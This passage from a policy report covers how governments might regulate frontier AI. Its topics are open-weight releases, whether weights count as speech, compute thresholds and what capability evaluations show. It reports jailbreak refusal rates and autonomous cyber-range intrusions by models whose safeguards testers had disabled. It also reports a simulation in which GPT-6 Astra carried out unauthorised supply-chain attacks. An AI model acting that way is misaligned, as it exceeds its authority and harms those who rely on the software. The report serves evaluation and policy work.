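Washington can delay an American model, but it has much less power over one that a Chinese company has already published. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Stout cites an assessment that it was "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early in the year. He then goes through the legal tools that might stop Americans from using it:

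- Export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain.
- The Entity List restricts what American firms may sell to a named company, but it does not prevent anyone from downloading that company's model.
- The law on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Stout thinks a ban would mostly protect a few American companies from competition. He wants open-weight models to remain available for defence, because billions of devices cannot each depend on a frontier subscription at $200 a month. He also thinks developers should guard their own APIs, since the company that runs an API sees the sign-ups, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator could. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more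 than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation.

The same facts also support government control of releases. The White House says Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable and used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. If that is right, the gap between American models and open-weight ones is only a few months partly because security is weak, and better protection of APIs and chips would lengthen it. Delaying the release of an American model would then gain more time than opponents assume.

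Some control also remains after publication. Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that controls still work at the right chokepoints. Stout himself expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance in court. Officials could, for example, bar a model from government contracts or restrict companies that offer it as a service. Neither measure would do much to stop an attacker who has already downloaded the weights and owns the hardware to run them.

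Much of the industry opposes going further. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that 77 companies and organisations signed a July letter against broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia put the letter together, OpenAI and Google signed days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic has never released one, so commercial interest could explain both positions.

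### Favouritism and pressure on speech

A government that can hold back a model can also set conditions for approving it. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how this happened in China. From 2022, internet platforms had to register their algorithms with the state. In 2023 the rules extended to public generative AI services, which also had to undergo security assessments. Registration then became a form of licensing, as regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and adhered to "core socialist values".

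American courts and elections make the same outcome less likely, but the present system could still be abused. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders couldn't tell if it had, because the rules are unpublished. He also notes that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI" and fought Anthropic in court, so it is easy to imagine the government pressuring companies over what their models say.

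Heath, writing in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, thinks the largest developers may welcome such an arrangement. Executive Order 14409 does not define a trusted partner or limit the head start these partners get, so a developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to a few partners indefinitely. Agencies write the framework with AI developers, and the order mentions no other group. One law firm has already advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status, which Heath considers a sign of patronage.

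Free-market groups share some of these concerns. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praises Trump's executive order for rejecting licensing but warns about officials choosing frontier models and partners. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants clear limits on the government's power to punish AI companies.

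Loesel and Conner disagree about the remedy. Loesel would keep testing voluntary and leave it to CAISI, an approach that needs no new law. He wrote this in May, before the June restrictions showed how little a voluntary programme protects a company. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional right to overrule the decision. Conner's proposal addresses the danger of abuse more directly, because it would bind officials whichever legal authority they used.

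### Published standards in place of improvised control

Ball calls the administration's fears about frontier models legitimate and says he warned of the same risks when he worked in the White House. He objects to a system in which no company can find out what it must do to get a model approved, rather than to all oversight. He says the officials did not know either, so their natural response to every request was to refuse it.

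Ball would start from the developers' own safety frameworks, make the state disclosure laws federal, and have licensed private auditors check compliance. Different auditors could specialise in cyber risks, biology, or how a company supervises AI that helps to build its successors. Congress could require certification or reward it, for instance with protection from some lawsuits or a rule that agencies buy only from certified companies. Insurers and large customers would probably add pressure too. He also hopes that foreign governments would trust a private auditor more than an American agency, which could spare developers repeated audits abroad.

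Ball admits that the auditors would at first be checking companies against promises the companies wrote themselves. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write a really good standard, and that auditors would learn by working inside the laboratories. Ball was affiliated with the campaign group Fathom and was about to join OpenAI.

Many of the security experts who opposed the June restrictions would accept some rules. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories disagreed on whether to regulate AI at all but agreed that any controls should rest on scientific evaluation, transparency and democratic rule-making.

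### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, known as prior restraints. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, classify limits on open release or API access as prior restraints. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

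In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, programmers argued that source code was speech. A federal appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) because people use code to exchange ideas about programming. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. Few people could learn anything by reading billions of numbers. An essay in Lawfare contends instead that language models represent human expression and have a claim to full protection as "pure speech", though it acknowledges that this is contestable.

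Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate issue. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that it does, because the public has a right to receive information from any source. He also cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, and compares a developer's choices in training a model to an editor's. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* counters that a chatbot's answer is hardly a message from one person to another, since it may call Paul the best Beatle when the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. Salib takes a middle position and would give outputs the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

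The answer decides how strictly a court examines a law. As the Institute for Law and AI explains, strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. Courts apply it by default to laws that regulate speech based on its content, usually including laws that compel specific statements. Mandatory disclosure, the main alternative to government testing, therefore also carries some constitutional risk. Rules on commercial speech face an easier test, intermediate scrutiny.

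Recent Supreme Court decisions partly support both sides. In *Moody*, the Court treated the selection of posts as expression but sent the cases back to lower courts because the record was too limited. In Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, Ball thought some justices doubted that an AI system simply carries out a person's will, and concluded that the First Amendment might not stop burdensome regulation. In January 2025 the Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about a foreign government collecting Americans' data, regardless of the videos' content. The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation.

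By that reasoning, the government has a better chance in court restricting a model for what it can do, such as attacking a power grid, than for the opinions it expresses. A rule for open-weight models would still be hard to write. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

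Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that a licensing law include First Amendment protections even though the status of weights is unsettled. The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The censor must go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Later cases also require narrow and definite standards, which would be hard to meet with a classified benchmark.

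The FRONTIER Act would satisfy only part of what *Freedman* requires. Its provisional orders would be brief and open to immediate constitutional challenge, but the developer would have to sue, and a final order could keep the model off the market during the case. Anthropic's suggestion that an agency should have to go to court for each remedy is closer to the *Freedman* standard.

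## Whether training compute still identifies the models that matter

A law first has to identify the right models, and most laws still start from training compute. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, criticized this approach in July 2024. Ansari quotes her argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which in her view made fixed thresholds shortsighted. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers that draws on her essay, argues that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, because cleaner data, fine-tuning and new designs also improve it. It adds that a model's danger depends on its safeguards and how people use it, as well as on its capability. Defenders of thresholds accept this second point, which is why they treat compute only as a first filter. They and the critics mainly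 disagree about how well compute indicates capability.

The largest training runs have kept growing since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But capability has been improving faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering.

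Some small models have overtaken much larger ones as a result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses 1,324 benchmark scores to put 179 models on a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and its much smaller o4-mini scored 2.47. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that o4-mini probably took less than 10²⁵. If so, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one. The compute figures are estimates from outside the company, and the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is more dangerous.

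### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. One is to split a model into many "experts" and use only a few at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. Another is to filter the training data so that less compute goes to low-quality material.

Researchers measure the combined effect by asking how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues began with three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the large and small versions share the same algorithms and data, so comparing them reveals how much capability extra compute buys by itself. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on their scale. Frontier models improved by another 0.297 units a year that extra compute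 could not explain. That gives:

yearly efficiency gain = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A developer would therefore need about a sixth as much compute after one year. The range is wide, from no gain to a factor of 50, mainly because the estimate for Llama is based on only twelve models.

Other estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho includes post-training and guesses that the factor is about 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. He thinks better data accounts for much of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute. Ho and colleagues also got a higher figure, 9 instead of 6, when they followed the most efficient models rather than the most capable. The most efficient models matter more to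 a regulator who worries about who can copy a dangerous model.

There is also a case for a much lower figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most gains work like this, developers with little compute benefit least, and thresholds stay useful for longer. The estimated yearly gain at 10²³ FLOP is a factor of 2.23. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and it leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

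The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok-3. The legal thresholds stay where they are while the compute needed for that capability falls:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | Below the American 10²⁶ after | Below the EU's 10²⁵ after |
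|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 24 months | 59 months |
| 6 times | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 26 months |
| 10 times | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 8 months | 20 months |
| 60 times | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 11 months |

In every row, the threshold covers the first model with the capability, because that model took a very large training run, but not the models that catch up later. Moonshot's experience fits the slower end of the table. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts K3's efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released a year earlier.

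### Distillation and reuse

A developer can also build a capable model through distillation, which trains a student model on the answers of a stronger existing model, the teacher. Those answers are cleaner and more relevant than ordinary web text, so the student needs less data. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a student kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers now distill their own models too. Moonshot trained nine teachers for K3, each for one kind of work and one level of effort, and then distilled them into a single model.

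Even the EU's relatively broad way of counting compute, which includes synthetic data, hardly registers distillation. Take the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories collected. Assume 5,000 tokens per exchange and a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹⁰) = 8 × 10²² FLOP

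That is less than 1% of the EU threshold. Most of the compute went into training the teacher, and on a natural reading of the rules the student's developer does not have to count it.

A simpler method is reuse, in which the developer starts from existing weights instead of random numbers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Solar Open 2, a language model with a Korean focus, was built by transferring selected weights from its predecessor into a larger design. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot then trained that base model on another 15 trillion tokens to make Kimi K2.5, which it said could outperform OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on several benchmarks, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

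The extra tokens took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing pre-training for K2.5 to 5.9 × 10²⁴. Post-training would have had to add about 70% more for the model to reach 10²⁵. The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used in training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one big run into several small ones. The total is harder to track when a different company continues the training, because it may not know how much compute the original developer used.

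### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results. Most current laws count the compute it uses, so it does not fall outside them in the way distillation does. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than a FLOP of pre-training, and outsiders cannot tell which. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate even a growth trend. Moonshot gave some indication of the scale when it reported creating 51.2 million isolated virtual machines for K3's reinforcement learning and evaluation.

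The indirect evidence is suggestive. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. The speedup also began several months before the first reasoning models came out, so reinforcement learning probably does not explain all of it.

A finished model also performs better when it computes for longer, either by writing out more reasoning before it answers or by trying the same problem many times and keeping the best attempt. If a model has a 5% chance of writing working attack code on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 51% after 14 tries and 90% after 45. Repeated tries work well in hacking, where the attacker can run the code to see whether it succeeds, but badly where checking an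 answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

More inference compute brings diminishing returns. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derive a pattern already observed in experiments, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so an attack that needs $10,000 of computing this year may need $1,000 to $2,000 next year.

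None of the compute thresholds in force applies to the computing used to run a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that thinks longer or samples many answers. The hundredfold figure is an illustration, and the saving will vary greatly between tasks. The same weights can therefore be harmless with a small computing budget and dangerous with a large one, even though their training compute is identical.

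### Kimi K3 and the two thresholds

Kimi K3 is a good test of the thresholds because it is highly capable and its weights are free to download. Shortly after its release in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 57.1 on its index of general ability, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7 and the next-best open-weight model scored 51.1.

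With 104 billion active parameters, K3 needed about 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per training token. Pre-training would pass the EU threshold at 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Moonshot used for K2, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP at 160 trillion. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and post-training would have had to use more than four times that amount for the total to reach the American threshold.

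K3 is therefore probably above the EU threshold and well below the American one. If so, releasing it did not make Moonshot a frontier developer under California law, even though K3 outscored a recent Anthropic model and can no longer be withdrawn. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, might fall below both thresholds. Pre-training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

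This is the most serious evidence against a threshold of 10²⁶. If the White House is right that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable, part of K3's ability came from another company's compute, but that would not make K3 any less capable. However, the Artificial Analysis index measures general ability, and a model can score well on it without being much help to someone making a weapon.

### Too many models above the line

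Compute thresholds also cover models that no longer need much attention. The original GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is far behind current models. A new model of the same size and ability would still meet the EU's compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more such models will appear.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They first projected the world's total computing for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and assumed that the largest run each year would take between 5% and 50% of it. Running the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions produced these totals for models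 released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median forecast is that 48 new models will cross the EU threshold in 2028, nearly one a week. Not all would be subject to the law, because some developers will not sell in Europe and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But companies that heavily modify someone else's model could add to the total.

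The forecast for 2026 is hard to check because the best public count is old. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the latest from mid-2025, and 22 more that might be. These counts are consistent with the forecast of 45 for the end of that year. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that people expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, which also fits. But Epoch rates its estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, and those inferences are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

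Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a headline estimate of about 30 models above the American threshold by the start of 2027. The estimate is about 10 if investment stalls, and about 80 if investment booms and spreads across many companies. By 2030, the totals in these two scenarios are 61 and 528. Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions once, so a law that treats each version separately would cover more models.

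### Moving the line

France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France has a direct interest, since Epoch's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, at about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission's research arm published a study of the question in October 2025 (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

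Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would mean the AI Office no longer had to oversee most older models. Of the 33 on Epoch's list, only Grok-3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that figure, though eight have no estimate. But the higher threshold would probably also exclude K3, so it makes sense only if the Commission is ready to designate capable models that fall below it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from progress in algorithms, arguing that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute. But to keep up with a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the EU would have to cut its threshold from 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. After three years it would be below 10²³, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model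 as general-purpose. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ in May 2025, most of them presumably harmless. *The Closing Window* accepts that compute-based control would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

A relative threshold would keep regulators' workload steady. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Regulators could recalculate the threshold every three months. The median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of about 6 to 35. The number barely rises because the threshold moves up with the frontier.

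The weakness of a relative threshold is that it rises with the largest training run, even as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10²⁵ and would probably miss K3. If the largest run grew fivefold over the next year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶. One company could also exempt its rivals by training a single enormous model. Developers would have to know the size of the largest run, which its owner usually keeps secret. The approach suits a government that wants to examine the newest models, but it does little about dangerous capabilities spreading to models trained with less compute.

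### Counting use and testing capability

Some of the compute that training thresholds miss is used after a model's release, so lawmakers could try to regulate it at that stage. Ansari reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict computing at the time of use and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis. For example, an AI company knows which customers send millions of requests. But these methods work mainly when the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it where no provider sees the requests. Monitoring ordinary customers this closely would intrude on their privacy.

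A legal threshold on the compute used to run a model would also be awkward because, although the developer sets the training compute, customers decide how long the model works on their problems. It is unclear why the developer's duties should change when one customer spends a very large sum on a single task. It makes more sense to require developers to test a model at several compute budgets, including one larger than most customers can afford today, because falling prices will soon put that budget within reach of many more people.

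Adding a capability test is the most promising remedy because it addresses every source of error. A model would score the same whether it gained its skill from a teacher model, a better algorithm or a huge training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers could avoid such a rule by never looking for dangers, but this objection is weaker if outsiders run the test. The benchmark scale that Ho and colleagues built could serve as a first screen. It uses published scores and takes seconds to compute, although developers can train for benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues found that some models specialise in ways that a single number does not show.

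Screening open-weight models by their published scores comes too late. Developers would need to run a short set of standard tests before release, with a compute threshold low enough to include models like K3 and V4 Pro, perhaps 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of models above the threshold would only have to run the tests and report the scores, and a high score would trigger the heavier duties. The EU's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP is the closest existing equivalent. American legislators would have to write such a threshold into law.

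### The evidence that is missing

The most useful number for lawmakers would be the time between the first model with a particular dangerous capability and the first model below the compute threshold with the same capability. Nobody has measured this well. Estimates of efficiency gains use general benchmarks, but skill in hacking may spread to models trained with less compute faster or slower than skill in biology.

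Measuring the delay would require running the same dangerous-capability tests on models of many sizes, including cheap ones that current laws don't cover, and testing each model at several computing budgets. Developers would have to disclose how much compute went into pre-training and post-training, and which teacher models or earlier weights they used. Larger controlled experiments could also show whether efficiency gains depend on scale at the sizes that laws cover.

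A delay of two years would leave time for an annual review to adjust the threshold. If the delay were five months, as the fastest estimate implies for the US threshold, a model trained with less compute could match the first one before an ordinary federal rule took effect.

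## What evaluations can and cannot show a regulator

A capability test can identify a dangerous model that a compute threshold misses, but only if it measures the ability that makes the model dangerous. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on an index of general ability. The same month, CAISI (2026) reported that K3 never achieved the most serious result in a test based on 41 software flaws, while the best models achieved it 20 times on average. An official who saw only the general score would have overestimated K3's hacking skill.

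### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest type of evaluation. Testers put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically, which makes it easy to compare models. A high score in virology shows that a model knows the subject, but not that a beginner could use its answers in a laboratory. Marking also gets harder as models improve. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions benchmarks on which models already outperform the expert graders. When that happens, nobody can be sure whether an unexpected answer is wrong.

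In an agent task, testers give the model tools and a goal, then check whether it reached the goal. Many cyber tasks are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

The institute also measures these tasks by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete at this success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend.

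Each of these puzzles tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, as one of its staff explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A range called The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a planted attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers can see how far a model gets even if it doesn't finish. A model that does finish can carry out a whole attack by itself on a network that, like this one, is small and weakly defended, with nobody watching for intruders.

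Uplift studies measure whether a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide participants into a group that can use the model and a group that can't, then compare their results. This is the most direct way to study misuse by beginners, but it is slow. The models in the biggest public laboratory trial were at least six months old when the results came out.

In a safeguard evaluation, experts try to get a protected model to do what its developer forbids. If they succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, but if they fail, they have shown only that they did not find one in the time they had. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working,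 an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the true figure could be quite different.

Tests of a model's own conduct put it in a situation where it could do something unauthorised and record whether it does. For example, UK AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Such a test can show that a model misbehaves under particular conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, because a small change in the scenario may change the result.

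### Two OpenAI models on a hardened network

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route in.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The corporate, management and research systems are separate. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for attacks. Each model started with a computer connected to the network but no login. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems without hints.

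EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models designed experiments to test their ideas about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

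Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. No security staff were watching the network, and no AI system was responding to attacks. A good security team would have had many chances to notice the intruder during a 15-hour run, but the test does not estimate how often it would have. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.

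An error in the router's configuration also let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so nobody knows how often they would have succeeded on the network as designed. The error probably does not explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

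Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Officials can conclude that both Astra models can get through a fairly well-protected network on their own when nobody is trying to stop them. They cannot infer from this how likely the models are to break into a particular bank. Unlike Zero Energy, a bank has employees, old equipment and usually cloud services, which could help an attacker as easily as hinder one.

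### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hacking ability can be tested entirely on computers, but making a biological weapon also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of that skill. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

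The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone had safety training and, before the random assignment, a four-hour lesson in using AI. Nobody received a laboratory protocol, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged success did not know which group a participant was in.

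The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

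The AI group did somewhat better on the intermediate steps, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

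AI helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The two studies used different tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that good answers only partly translate into success in the lab.

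Hong and colleagues' trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks. It is not evidence that the models were useless. Current models are also far more capable. The trial did not include people with laboratory training, who might gain more from AI than novices do or need it less.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They ran only a few cyber evaluations because of how the model was hosted at the time. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model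 at hacking. But K3 fell short of the final stage on all 41 flaws. At that stage, the attacker can run any code on the target.

On The Last Ones, a test that simulates a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

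The testers disabled the safeguards on the American models but not on K3. This probably had little effect on the comparison, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack the simulated network.

The assessment supports the conclusion that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking in July. It also shows that K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without human help once it has access. One success in ten attempts is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The assessment is less useful for setting an upper limit on what people can do with K3, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on hacking and give it better tools.

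### Why a score can mislead

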